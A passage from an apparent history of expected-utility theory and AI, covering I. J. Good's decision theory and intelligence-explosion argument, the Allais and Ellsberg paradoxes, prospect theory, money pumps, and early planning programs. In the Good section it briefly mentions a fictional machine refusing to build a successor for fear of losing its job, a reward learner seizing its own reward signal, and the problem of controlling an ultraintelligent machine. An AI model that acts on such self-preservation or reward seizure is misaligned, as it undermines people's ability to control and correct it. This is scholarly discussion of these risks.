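Irving John Good was better placed than Wiener to describe a future machine as an expected-utility maximizer. He was a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on German naval codes during the war. Afterwards he became one of the founders of Bayesian decision theory, in which people start from personal probabilities, revise them as evidence comes in, and act to maximize expected utility. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains the best-known early argument that a machine cleverer than people would set off an "intelligence explosion", but he connected his work on such machines to his decision theory less than later readers might expect.

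Good applied his Bayesian views outside statistics too. According to Gizmodo, he gave the existence of God a small positive probability, because someone who starts at zero can never learn otherwise, even if God appears.

### Paying for honest probabilities

In September 1951 Good gave a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in Cambridge, which he published as *Rational Decisions* (1952). His basic recommendation was to maximize expected utility. Savage's book was more than two years away, and few British statisticians wanted anything to do with personal probabilities.

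A firm that follows Good's advice needs probabilities, and it may have to buy them from an expert who gains by exaggerating. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7, and the firm pays her £100 times the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs. Her expected payment is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = £58 if she reports 0.7, but £70 if she reports 1.

Good proposed basing the fee on the logarithm of the probability. In a simple version for yes-or-no questions, the fee in pounds is 100 × log₂(2q), where q is the probability she gave to what happened. If the fee is negative, she pays the firm.

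| Reported chance of rain | Fee if it rains | Fee if it stays dry | Expected fee if she believes 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| 0.7 | £49 | −£74 | £12 |
| 0.9 | £85 | −£232 | −£10 |

Whatever probability she believes, she does best by reporting it. If she believes p and reports q, her expected fee depends on p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is highest at q = p. Good also mentioned a connection with information theory. In this version, her expected fee is £100 for each bit by which her uncertainty is less than that of a coin toss. The scheme assumes that she values money in proportion to its amount, since a forecaster who dreaded the £74 loss would report a probability closer to 0.5 than the one she believed.

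### The cost of thinking

Anyone who tried to maximize expected utility over every option and consequence would not finish calculating in time to act. Good kept the principle but counted the effort of calculation as a disutility. He later called maximization that ignores this effort type I rationality, and maximization that includes it type II.

Suppose a manager's first guess about which supplier to use would save her firm £400 on average. An afternoon of analysis would raise the saving to £430, but her afternoon is worth £50. She should do the analysis by the type I standard but act on her guess by the type II standard, because the analysis would leave the firm with £380 after subtracting the value of her time.

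Type II rationality can justify much of the behaviour Simon described, including a house seller's decision to take the first good offer. But Simon's objection still applies, because working out that the analysis is worth only £30 also takes time. Type II rationality is therefore hard to turn into exact instructions for a machine, although AI researchers later built programs that treat a computation as an action and count the time it takes against it.

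Good also demanded less of people's beliefs than Savage did. Good regarded probabilities as only partially ordered, so a person may be unable to say which of two events is more likely. She might say only that the chance of rain is between 0.1 and 0.3. With the utilities from the umbrella example (1 for walking dry without an umbrella, 0.8 for walking dry with one, 0 for getting soaked), she maximizes expected utility by leaving the umbrella at home if the chance is 0.1 and by taking it if the chance is 0.3, so she can't decide by maximization alone.

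### Why free information cannot hurt

The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should collect more evidence if their probabilities are already correct for the evidence they have. Good answered in a short 1967 note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. He proved that someone who maximizes expected utility never lowers it by looking at new evidence before choosing, provided the evidence is free.

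Take the umbrella again, with a 0.3 chance of rain. Without more information, she takes it and expects 0.8. Now suppose she can hear a free forecast. On 40 per cent of such mornings it is "wet", and the chance of rain is then 0.6. On the other 60 per cent it is "dry", and the chance of rain is then 0.1. (These average to 0.3, as they must.)

| Forecast | Probability | Take umbrella | Leave umbrella | Best choice |
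|---|---|---|---|---|
| wet | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | take |
| dry | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | leave |

If she listens, she expects 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.86, which is 0.06 more than before. She could always have ignored the forecast and taken the umbrella anyway, for 0.8. The general proof is the same comparison. Write EU(a | e) for the expected utility of action a after evidence e. Then

max over a of Σ P(e) · EU(a | e) ≤ Σ P(e) · [max over a of EU(a | e)]

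The left side is the best she can do by choosing one action now to use for every e, and the right side is the best she can do by choosing after she sees e. For each e, the right side uses the highest available value, so no single action chosen in advance can beat it. The two sides are equal if the same action is best for every e.

Frank Ramsey proved this decades before Good, in a note published only in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) credits Savage as well as Good, and extends the result to evidence that is itself uncertain.

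The theorem requires both that the information be free and that getting it not change the situation the agent is deciding about. A bank clerk who learns the combination of the safe may be worse off if robbers know that she has learned it, because they now have a reason to threaten her. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* uses cases where the proof's assumptions fail to argue that the theorem is plainly false when stated without them. Wheeler reports a piece of Bayesian lore that the supposed exceptions conceal a cost of learning. That is a reasonable way to describe the clerk's case, but it makes the theorem less useful as advice, since she must find the hidden costs before she knows whether the information is free.

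### The explosion argument

Good's paper of 1965 grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. It is nearly sixty pages long, and the explosion argument takes up about one paragraph. He had made the point before, and among the earlier places he cited was a book review from 1951, the year of his lecture on rational decisions. The argument has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
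2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The fourth step needs another premise, although Good thought it followed "unquestionably". A machine that designs better than any person may still be unable to design something much better than itself. Suppose the first machine's ability is 100. If each machine designs a successor 50% more able than itself, the tenth successor has an ability of about 5,800. If the first improvement is 50 points and each later one is half the size of the one before, no successor ever reaches 200. Good had no evidence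 about which pattern was more likely. He answered an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when people could make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one.

Good discussed control only in the fifth step, and his reasoning there is circular. People are to learn from the machine how to control it, so the machine has to be cooperative before they know how to make it cooperative. Good remarked that it was curious how seldom anyone made this point outside science fiction, and then discussed the machine's price.

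### A megakeynes, plus or minus

The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good called this amount a keynes and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million of them, a megakeynes, because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that anyone would raise more than a thousandth of a keynes to build one, but he thought that even a very small chance of success would justify spending that much. On his figures, the expected gain exceeds the cost if the chance of success is above one in a billion.

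This is an expected-value calculation of the kind Good recommended in 1952, though in pounds rather than utilities. But he wrote that the sign of the machine's value was uncertain, since the human race might become redundant. Suppose success would be worth plus one megakeynes with probability 0.51 and minus one with probability 0.49. A successful project is then worth 20,000 keynes on average. If we swap the two probabilities, it is worth minus 20,000 keynes, and the project would not be worth funding however likely it was to succeed. The decision depends on these probabilities, which Good did not estimate.

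The paper nevertheless opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. (In autobiographical notes of 1998, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention*, Good suspected that "survival" should be "extinction".)

### What the machine was made of

Most of the paper is a theory of the brain, because Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a huge artificial neural network. He built on the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that an idea corresponds to a cell assembly, a large group of neurons active together for about half a second. Good added subassemblies, smaller groups that stay active for perhaps ten seconds more and help to set off the next assembly. He used them to explain how a prodigy could recite hundreds of digits of pi. After the prodigy recites 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, subassemblies for all six digits are still active, each faded by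 a different amount, and together they trigger the assembly for 5.

In one of Good's formulas, the assembly that fires next is the one with the highest probability given those that fired before it. So his machine maximizes a probability as it thinks, but the formula has no term for how useful a thought would be.

Good also needed something to prevent an assembly from spreading through the whole network. He adopted the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's idea of a control centre deep in the brain. In Good's version, the centre stimulates the cortex when activity is low and inhibits it when activity is high, which he described as negative feedback. His ultraintelligent machine would therefore have a central regulator that worked much like a thermostat. He had some sympathy for Ashby's view that a wide range of machines might behave intelligently if they had enough connections, and suggested that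 money and complexity could partly replace clever design.

The machine would learn by positive and negative reinforcement, as a child does. A connection that had just helped activate or inhibit a neuron would have a small chance of becoming stronger, and an unused one would have a small chance of becoming weaker. Good assumed that the human brain has pleasure centres that do the reinforcing, for example when a baby makes a sound that matches one it has just heard. He did not say that the machine would calculate how to maximize reinforcement.

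Good uses expected utility in the design mainly when he discusses noisy signals. A rational listener who half-hears a word would work out the probability of each possible word, then use those probabilities and the utilities to choose among them. But keeping every possibility takes storage and time, so Good thought that a brain or machine should usually settle on one word, or keep a few candidates with their probabilities. This is type II rationality applied to hearing. Good never gave the machine a utility function over states of the world, and he did not specify its long-term goals.

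### Whether the explosion needs a maximizer

The steps up to the explosion don't refer to the machine's goals either. They require only a machine better than people at designing machines. Suppose engineers ask a program for a design 10 per cent better than itself, and the program stops as soon as it finds one. They build the new machine and repeat the request. After 25 rounds they have a machine almost eleven times as good as the first, although every machine in the series was a satisficer. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) also don't mention goals when they describe an intelligence explosion as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity.

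In this example, though, the engineers keep the process going and can stop asking. The machines would continue without them only if something in the machines made them do so. Good touched on this with a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He thought such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment, but he did not explain why it would. A utility function with no attainable maximum would give it a reason, and later writers derived self-improvement, among other drives, from maximization.

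*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* assumes a future AI whose utility function assigns value to states of the world. It excludes learners whose only goal is to maximize expected reward, because such a learner might seize control of its own reward signal and might never become superintelligent. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects that studies of superintelligence have typically assumed a rational agent directed by a utility function, an abstraction that began as an idealized model of human decision makers. His description fits much of the later literature, but not Good's paper.

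### Ethical machines

Good returned to the subject in a 1970 article on the social effects of computers. Again weighing consequences by their probabilities, he argued that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine deserved attention because the effects, good or bad, would be so large. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

In "Ethical Machines" (1982), Good imagined a machine that could read the existing literature on ethics, infer one or more consistent ethical systems from it, and work out what they implied. He thought an ultraintelligent machine ought to be able to do this, and that this was one reason not to fear it. But a machine could work out what an ethical system requires without following it, just as a historian can work out what a code of duelling required without fighting a duel. Knowledge of ethics would help an expected-utility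 maximizer predict what people would approve of, but the machine would act on that knowledge only so far as doing so raised its expected utility.

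## Allais, Ellsberg and the reading of violations as human error, 1952–2008

Good recommended maximizing expected utility whether or not people actually did it, but this left open whether sensible people would want to follow the rule once they saw which choices it required. Maurice Allais thought they would not. At a colloquium on risk in Paris in May 1952, he presented Savage with some hypothetical choices, and Savage answered in ways that violated the axioms he was writing a book to defend.

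### Allais's two questions

Allais's best-known problem has two parts. The first is a choice between A and B, and the second between C and D:

- A: 100 million francs for certain
- B: 500 million with probability 0.10, 100 million with probability 0.89, nothing with probability 0.01
- C: 100 million with probability 0.11, otherwise nothing
- D: 500 million with probability 0.10, otherwise nothing

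Heukelom calculates that, at the exchange rate Savage used, the prizes were worth about $285,000 and $1.4 million in 1952. Many people choose A, which makes them rich for certain, and then choose D, because the probabilities 0.10 and 0.11 look almost the same but the prizes look very different.

No utility function fits that pair of choices. Write u(0), u(100) and u(500) for the utilities of the three outcomes. Choosing A over B means that

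u(100) > 0.10 · u(500) + 0.89 · u(100) + 0.01 · u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 · u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 · u(100) > 0.10 · u(500) + 0.01 · u(0)

Choosing D over C means that

0.10 · u(500) + 0.90 · u(0) > 0.11 · u(100) + 0.89 · u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 · u(0) leaves

0.10 · u(500) + 0.01 · u(0) > 0.11 · u(100)

This reverses the earlier inequality. The contradiction holds for any three utilities, so supposing that the chooser is cautious or has little use for the extra 400 million doesn't remove it. A cautious maximizer takes A and C, and a bolder one takes B and D.

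### Savage corrects himself

Savage replied in *The Foundations of Statistics*. He imagined drawing one of 100 numbered tickets to settle each gamble. He used dollar prizes, but with Allais's prizes, in millions of francs, his table becomes:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

If the ticket is 12 or higher, A pays the same as B, and C the same as D. Savage concluded that he should think only about tickets 1 to 11, where A is identical to C and B to D. On those tickets he preferred the smaller prize for certain to ten chances in eleven of the larger one. So he kept A, switched from D to C, and wrote that he had corrected an error. He compared himself to a man who adds a $93.85 radio to a $2,134.56 car because the difference seems trifling, though he would not pay that much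 for a radio if he already owned the car.

Savage's table could not persuade Allais, because ignoring tickets 12 to 100 means applying the independence axiom, which the two men disagreed about. People like A because all hundred tickets pay, and they can't see that by looking at only eleven.

Mongin (2019) argues in *The Allais paradox* that Allais was making a claim about "the rational man" and not the real one. Later readers instead took the paradox as evidence that the theory describes people badly. Allais proposed to define rationality experimentally, by observing people whom we already have reason to consider rational. If such people understood the gambles and still chose A and D, he held, the axiom was wrong. Heukelom thinks Allais and Savage failed to find common ground because Allais treated each axiom as an empirical claim that observations could refute, while Savage wanted a general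 characterization. In Mongin's account, however, Allais thought only the choices of reasonable people could refute an axiom. Savage and Allais corresponded from December 1951 to March 1953, and Savage sent Allais a graph of his own utility for money, but neither gave way.

Savage did accept one kind of test, in which someone who has tentatively adopted a normative theory must study the cases where it seems to mislead him and decide, on reflection, whether to follow the theory or his first impression. Daniel Ellsberg soon presented him with a harder case of this kind.

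### Ellsberg's urns

Allais had given people the probabilities. In a 1961 article, Ellsberg questioned whether people always have probabilities of the kind Savage's theory assigns them. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second contains only red and black balls, in an unknown proportion. A person can win $100 by correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether they are betting on red or on black.

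Let p be the probability such a person assigns to red from the unknown urn. Her choice when betting on red implies that p is below 0.5. Her choice when betting on black implies that 1 − p is below 0.5, which means p is above 0.5, so no value of p is consistent with both choices.

Another of Ellsberg's examples shows a direct violation of the sure-thing principle. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

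| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| On black | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 |

People commonly prefer betting on red to betting on black, since they know there are 30 red balls, and then prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow", since they know there are 60 black and yellow balls in total. The yellow column is the same within each pair, so by Savage's principle it should not affect which bet they prefer.

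Ellsberg had tried such problems on colleagues at RAND and Harvard. According to Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, Ellsberg reported that Savage himself, tested in February 1958, was among those who deliberately broke the axioms, and Savage never denied it in print or in his surviving letters. This is awkward for the theory by Savage's own standard, because reflection had led him back to the axiom in Allais's problem but not in Ellsberg's.

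Howard Raiffa defended the axioms. When he showed his subjects the urn problems in a rearranged table, people who had violated the axioms began to follow them, and he concluded that people needed teaching. He also pointed out that anyone who dislikes the unknown urn can toss a coin to choose which colour to bet on, which gives her an even chance whatever the urn contains. Ellsberg replied that the table suppressed information people had good reason to use. Raiffa's coin argument is harder to answer, although once the coin has landed, the bettor again holds a bet on an urn she knows nothing about.

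Ellsberg called himself a "less exacting" Bayesian in the tradition of Good, who had allowed people's probabilities to be vague. He described his doctoral thesis as a 400-page letter meant to change Savage's mind. Zappia concludes from the correspondence that Savage would have considered a more realistic set of axioms if someone had worked one out. Nobody produced a convincing set until the 1980s, and in the meantime most decision theorists sided with Raiffa.

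### Explaining the axiom to people who break it

Savage and Allais each predicted what careful people would do after reflection, and psychologists could test their predictions. In a study published in 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business problems to 38 executives on a university course. He then showed them arguments for and against the answers that obeyed the axioms, and discussed the inconsistencies in their own answers with them. Most came to regard their violations as mistakes, but it is hard to tell how much of this was due to reflection and how much to politeness towards an interviewer who had noticed a contradiction.

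In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 students Allais's problem, then a written argument for Allais's position and one for Savage's, and let them choose again. Seventeen students broke the axiom at first, and 19 broke it after reading the arguments. The result was similar for Ellsberg's problem.

These experiments did not distinguish whether people accept a rule from whether they can see that a choice breaks it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) separated the two in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They paid people to report which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, had them choose between lotteries, and then let them revise anything that conflicted. Many people changed their lottery choices to fit the axioms, which supports Savage. However, some people may have selected rules simply because they looked appealing. In the online appendix, 60 per cent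 of participants selected all six axioms, but about 35 per cent also selected at least one control rule.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) modified the procedure in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. In the 2026 version of their paper, the share of people who endorsed an axiom at the start ranged from about 40 per cent to over 80 per cent, depending on the axiom. About a quarter of participants broke axioms in ways with a clear interpretation, and nearly 70 per cent of these violations were intentional. Some people seem to fit Savage's account and others Allais's. Economists who want to advise investors have to proceed without settling that disagreement. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, turn Savage's test into a method of measurement. They confront people with their inconsistencies and treat the choices made after reconsideration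 as the better guide to what those people want.

### Prospect theory

By the 1970s Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, both Israeli psychologists, had started a research programme on "heuristics and biases", the shortcuts people use to judge probabilities and the predictable errors they cause. In 1979 they turned to how people make choices. Their questions used hypothetical prizes in Israeli pounds, when a typical family earned about 3,000 pounds a month.

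| Choice | Probability | Prize | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair (95 people) | 1 | 3,000 | 80% |
| | 0.80 | 4,000 | 20% |
| Second pair (95 people) | 0.25 | 3,000 | 35% |
| | 0.20 | 4,000 | 65% |

The second pair of gambles divides both probabilities in the first pair by four, so an expected-utility maximizer who chooses the 3,000 option in one pair must choose it in the other. Kahneman and Tversky also gave 72 people a version of Allais's problem, with prizes of 2,400 and 2,500. In the first part, 82 per cent chose the certain prize. In the second, 83 per cent chose the gamble with the larger prize, and 61 per cent of people made both choices.

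Their explanation, prospect theory, replaces utilities of final wealth with values v(x) of gains and losses from a reference point, and gives losses more weight than gains. It also replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p), so a simple gamble on a gain is worth w(p) · v(x). Suppose that 3,000 has a value of 1 and 4,000 a value of 1.29, and that the probabilities 0.80, 0.25 and 0.20 have weights of 0.61, 0.29 and 0.26. The theory then predicts the majority choice in both pairs. A 0.80 chance of 4,000 is worth 0.61 × 1.29 = 0.79, less than the 1 for a certain 3,000. A 0.20 chance of 4,000 is worth 0.26 × 1.29 = 0.34, more than the 0.29 for a 0.25 chance of 3,000.

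Kahneman and Tversky offered this as a description. According to Zappia, Kahneman still maintained in 2003 that his work was not meant to question expected utility as a norm.

The Allais pattern may be less general than its fame suggests. Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reviewed 81 experiments and found the pattern fragile, according to *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022) on the economics blog Conversable Economist. The pattern appears most readily when the prizes are large and hypothetical, and when the experimenter presents each gamble as a list of probabilities rather than as a game in stages.

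### Who is wrong, the people or the axiom

The best evidence that people err comes from choices nobody wants to defend. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine they had just received 1,000 pounds and could either take 500 more or toss a coin for another 1,000. Another group imagined they had received 2,000 and could either give up 500 or toss a coin to lose 1,000 or nothing. Both groups were choosing between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Yet 84 per cent of the first group took the certain amount and 69 per cent of the second took the gamble. If wording alone can change choices this much, the fact that most people choose A and D is weak evidence that A and D are wise. Systematic violations are not in themselves a reason to revise the theory, just as systematic mistakes in arithmetic are not a reason to revise arithmetic.

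But an error in one problem doesn't prove an error in another, and several theorists have worked out norms that permit the disputed choices. Mark Machina, an American economist, showed in 1982 that much of the standard analysis of risk still holds without the independence axiom. In 1989 he gave the example of a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to picking one herself. Independence rules out this preference, because it implies that a random choice between two equally good options is no better than either, yet few people would call her irrational.

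David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa addressed Ellsberg's problem in 1989 by proposing that an agent may hold a set of probabilities and judge each act by its lowest expected utility over the set. The rule is cautious in the same way as Wald's, but they also gave axioms for it. For example, an agent might know only that the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn is between 0.3 and 0.7. If her utility is proportional to money, a $100 bet on either colour from that urn is worth $30 at worst, compared with $50 for the known urn, so she prefers the known urn for both colours.

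The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the Allais choices in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that besides utilities and probabilities, an agent may reasonably have an attitude to how the good and bad outcomes are spread. In her theory a gamble is worth its lowest utility plus each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. Take r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for Allais's three outcomes. Then:

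- A is worth 1
- B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- C is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D is worth 0.10² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.02

This agent chooses A and D by a definite rule, with fixed utilities and the correct probabilities.

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects to the standard itself. In his view a heuristic is rational if it works in the environment where people use it, and most real decisions resemble neither a lottery nor one of Savage's small worlds. One rule he and his colleagues proposed in 2006 starts with the worst outcomes and selects the option with the better one if they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize. Otherwise, it selects the option with the lower chance of its worst outcome if the chances differ by at least ten percentage points. If they don't, it selects the option with the larger top prize. The worst outcomes of A and B differ by 100 million,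 more than a tenth of 500 million, so the rule selects A. C and D have the same worst outcome, with chances of 0.89 and 0.90, so the rule selects D for its larger prize. Gigerenzer also cites a comparison of 14 methods for choosing investments, none of which consistently beat dividing the money equally, because their estimates of future returns were so unreliable. This is a serious objection to calculating with bad numbers, but it is less relevant to Allais's problem, where the numbers are given.

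### From human error to machine design

Once economists and psychologists treated expected utility as a norm rather than a description of people, they counted violations as human errors instead of evidence against the theory. For anyone designing a machine, this turned the evidence of human error into an argument for the model. Raiffa thought that people had to learn to obey the axioms, but an engineer could build them in, and would have no more reason to reproduce the Allais choices than to reproduce human arithmetic mistakes in a calculator. This argument assumes that the choices are errors. On Buchak's view, the designer would first have to find out how much risk the machine's owner is willing to bear, and on Gigerenzer's, the designer should study the environment where the machine will work.

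Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who had co-founded an institute to work on advanced AI, defended the error reading in three blog posts in January 2008. The argument in Yudkowsky (2008), *The Allais Paradox*, concerns human choosers, but nothing in it is specific to them. He offers these options:

- 1A: $24,000 for certain
- 1B: $27,000 with probability 33/34
- 2A: $24,000 with probability 0.34
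- 2B: $27,000 with probability 0.33

The second pair of gambles is the first pair played with probability 0.34, so preferring 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A violates the independence axiom. Allais took such preferences to reveal a flaw in the theory, whereas Yudkowsky thinks the flaw is in human psychology and warns that "there is always a price for leaving the Bayesian Way".

A player who prefers 1A to 1B but 2B to 2A can be turned into a money pump. The game starts at noon with the roll of a hundred-sided die, and it ends with no prize if the die shows more than 34. Otherwise, at 12:05, a switch determines whether the player gets 1A or 1B. The switch starts at A. Before noon the player is choosing between 2A and 2B, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the die shows 34 or less, she is now choosing between 1A and 1B, so she pays another penny to move it back to A.

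Many readers objected that certainty has a value of its own, or that someone might badly need $24,000. Yudkowsky answered in *Allais Malaise* that neither choice is irrational alone. A person who needs the money for an operation should choose 1A, but should then also choose 2A, because a 34 per cent chance of surviving is better than 33 per cent. In a comment on *Zut Allais!*, he wrote that, for this purpose, the step in probability from 0.33 to 0.34 must count the same as the step from 0.99 to 1. He conceded one good reason to value certainty, which is that a person who is sure of a prize due years later can borrow against it today.

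Other readers said that losing after turning down a sure $24,000 feels worse than losing a gamble that was unlikely to win anyway. If we count that regret as part of the outcome, the two losses have different utilities and the contradiction disappears. But any choices are consistent if we can describe outcomes as finely as we like. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), would therefore count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. This restriction is sensible, but it moves the dispute to whether regret is rational.

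One commenter found a simpler flaw in the money pump. A player who knows that she will pay to move the switch back has no reason to move it, so she leaves it at A and keeps both pennies. Kahneman and Tversky's results suggest that many people would not want to move it at all. They described their second pair of gambles as a two-stage game, with a 0.25 chance of reaching a choice between 3,000 for certain and a 0.80 chance of 4,000. Players had to choose before the game began, and 78 per cent of 141 people took the 3,000. When people are shown the stages, as Yudkowsky's player is, most stick with the safe option throughout and don't pay the pennies. They are still inconsistent, because they choose differently when the same gamble is presented in one stage.

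A better money pump works on a player with foresight. Suppose the switch starts at B and she can move it to A for free at 12:05. Before noon she wants it to stay at B, but she predicts that she will move it if the die lets her continue. So she would pay a penny now to have it glued in place, even though she could keep B for free by leaving the switch alone.

In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) use the same idea against Ellsberg, who had denied that avoiding the unknown urn amounts to "throwing away utility". A woman has a ticket that pays $99 if the ball from the known urn is red, and she prefers it to one that pays $100 if the ball from the unknown urn is red. She will be told whether the two balls match in colour and then offered a swap. If they match, the tickets win together, so she will want the $100 ticket. If they don't,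 the $100 ticket wins exactly when the known urn gives black, which seems to her as good a bet as red, so she will again want the $100 ticket. Because she foresees that she will swap either way, she trades her ticket now for one on the known urn that pays only $98 but can't be exchanged, even though she could have kept the $99 ticket by refusing to swap.

Both players lose money only because they cannot rely on themselves to carry out a plan. A resolute player decides before noon to leave the switch at B and does so, even when the die has made $24,000 certain. Gustafsson objects that a rational choice should depend only on what can still happen, and by 12:05 the die roll is past. The mother in Machina's example has an answer to this objection. When the coin has given the treat to one child and the other asks for a second toss, she refuses because they have already had a fair one. People need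 willpower to stick to a plan against a strong present preference, but a programmer can make a machine choose its whole plan at the start and then execute it. The risk of losing money this way therefore gives the programmer less reason to build in the independence axiom than it gives a person to adopt it.

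## From goals to utilities in AI planning, 1957–1995

Savage's axioms were available in the 1950s, but few AI researchers tried to build them into machines over the next thirty years or so. Outside games, a typical AI program stopped at the first solution that met its goal, as Newell and Simon's theorem prover did, rather than comparing solutions by expected utility.

### Goals as conditions

In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon began work on the General Problem Solver, a program meant to apply one method to many kinds of problem. The method, means-ends analysis, works like this:

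1. Compare the present situation with the goal and find the most important difference.
2. Look up an action that reduces differences of that kind.
3. If the action is possible now, take it. If not, make whatever it requires a new goal and return to step 1.

Suppose a woman in London wants to be in Edinburgh. The difference between where she is and where she wants to be is a long distance, which a train can reduce. To take a train she must be at the station, so getting to the station becomes a new goal, which she can achieve by walking.

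Like a regulator, the program works to close a gap, but it can take steps that temporarily widen it. If the station is south of the woman's house, she has to walk away from Edinburgh first, and a machine that only steered toward Edinburgh would never do that. The psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram noticed the resemblance between such programs and regulators. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), they built a theory of human action out of loops that test for a gap, act, and test again, as when someone hammers a nail until it is flush with the wood.

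The best-known planning program of the next decade was STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote in 1971 for Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. STRIPS represents a situation as a list of facts. Each action is defined by the facts it requires (its preconditions), the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. In a standard exercise, a monkey must reach bananas that hang from the ceiling. The action "climb the box" requires the monkey to be at the box, adds the fact that the monkey is on the box and deletes the fact that it is on the floor. The goal is a single fact, that the monkey is fed. The planner finds a sequence of actions that makes this fact true: walk to the box, push it under the bananas, climb it, eat.

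A STRIPS goal is a condition that a situation either meets or doesn't. If the goal is to be fed, a plan that takes an hour satisfies it as well as one that takes a minute. Each action has exactly one result, so STRIPS cannot represent a plan that might fail.

### Why early AI avoided probabilities

John McCarthy, who had organized the Dartmouth meeting, thought that a machine should reason about the world in logic. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) considered how such a machine could conclude that looking up someone's number and dialling it will lead to a conversation. The plan can fail if the page is missing from the telephone book, the person has fallen ill, or the telephone system is out of order, and nobody can list every such exception in advance.

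McCarthy and Hayes thought that machines would eventually have to reason about the probabilities of events, but they objected to attaching a number to every statement. They said it was unclear how to do this for statements about "all" or "some" things in a way that matched people's convictions, and that the information needed to choose the numbers was not ordinarily available. They tentatively proposed treating words such as "normally" and "probably" as logical operators instead.

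Medical diagnosis showed how many probabilities a program might need. With 10 diseases, which can occur in any combination, and 10 symptoms, a complete table of probabilities has more than a million entries. If we assume that each patient has exactly one of the diseases, and that the symptoms are independent of each other once the disease is known, 109 numbers are enough. Early diagnostic programs made these assumptions, and some worked surprisingly well. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, a 1991 survey by Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, cites a British program of the early 1970s that diagnosed acute abdominal pain correctly in over 90 per cent of cases, while expert physicians averaged 65 to 80 per cent. Doctors still made little use of such programs, which were awkward to operate, and critics called the method "Idiot's Bayes" because its assumptions were so often false.

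Researchers turned to systems of if-then rules. Edward Shortliffe's MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, recommended antibiotics using hundreds of rules that he and his colleagues had obtained from specialists. Each rule had a certainty factor between −1 and 1 for how strongly its evidence counted for or against a conclusion. If two rules support the same conclusion with factors x and y, both positive, MYCIN combines them as

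x + y − xy

so factors of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.8. In a test published in 1979, outside experts found 65 per cent of MYCIN's treatments for meningitis acceptable, a higher rate than any of five Stanford specialists achieved.

Certainty factors measure how much the evidence changes a belief, so they leave out how common a disease is. Mononucleosis and Hodgkin's disease can look alike under a microscope. If a tissue sample fits both equally well, but mononucleosis is twenty times as common among patients who have such samples taken, the odds are twenty to one in its favour. MYCIN's formula would rate the two diseases as equal. Henrion and colleagues describe a simple test in which certainty factors responded to evidence only half as strongly as they should have, and moved in the wrong direction in a quarter of cases. They add that MYCIN's own task tolerated such errors, which had no serious effect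 on the treatments it recommended.

### The hungry monkey

One early attempt to combine planning with utilities used the monkey-and-bananas problem. *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II* (1977), by Feldman and Robert Sproull, assigned a utility of 200 to being fed and a cost to each step: 13 for walking to the box, 36 for pushing it, 20 for climbing and 5 for eating. The box was wooden with probability 0.8, and otherwise it was cardboard and would collapse under the monkey.

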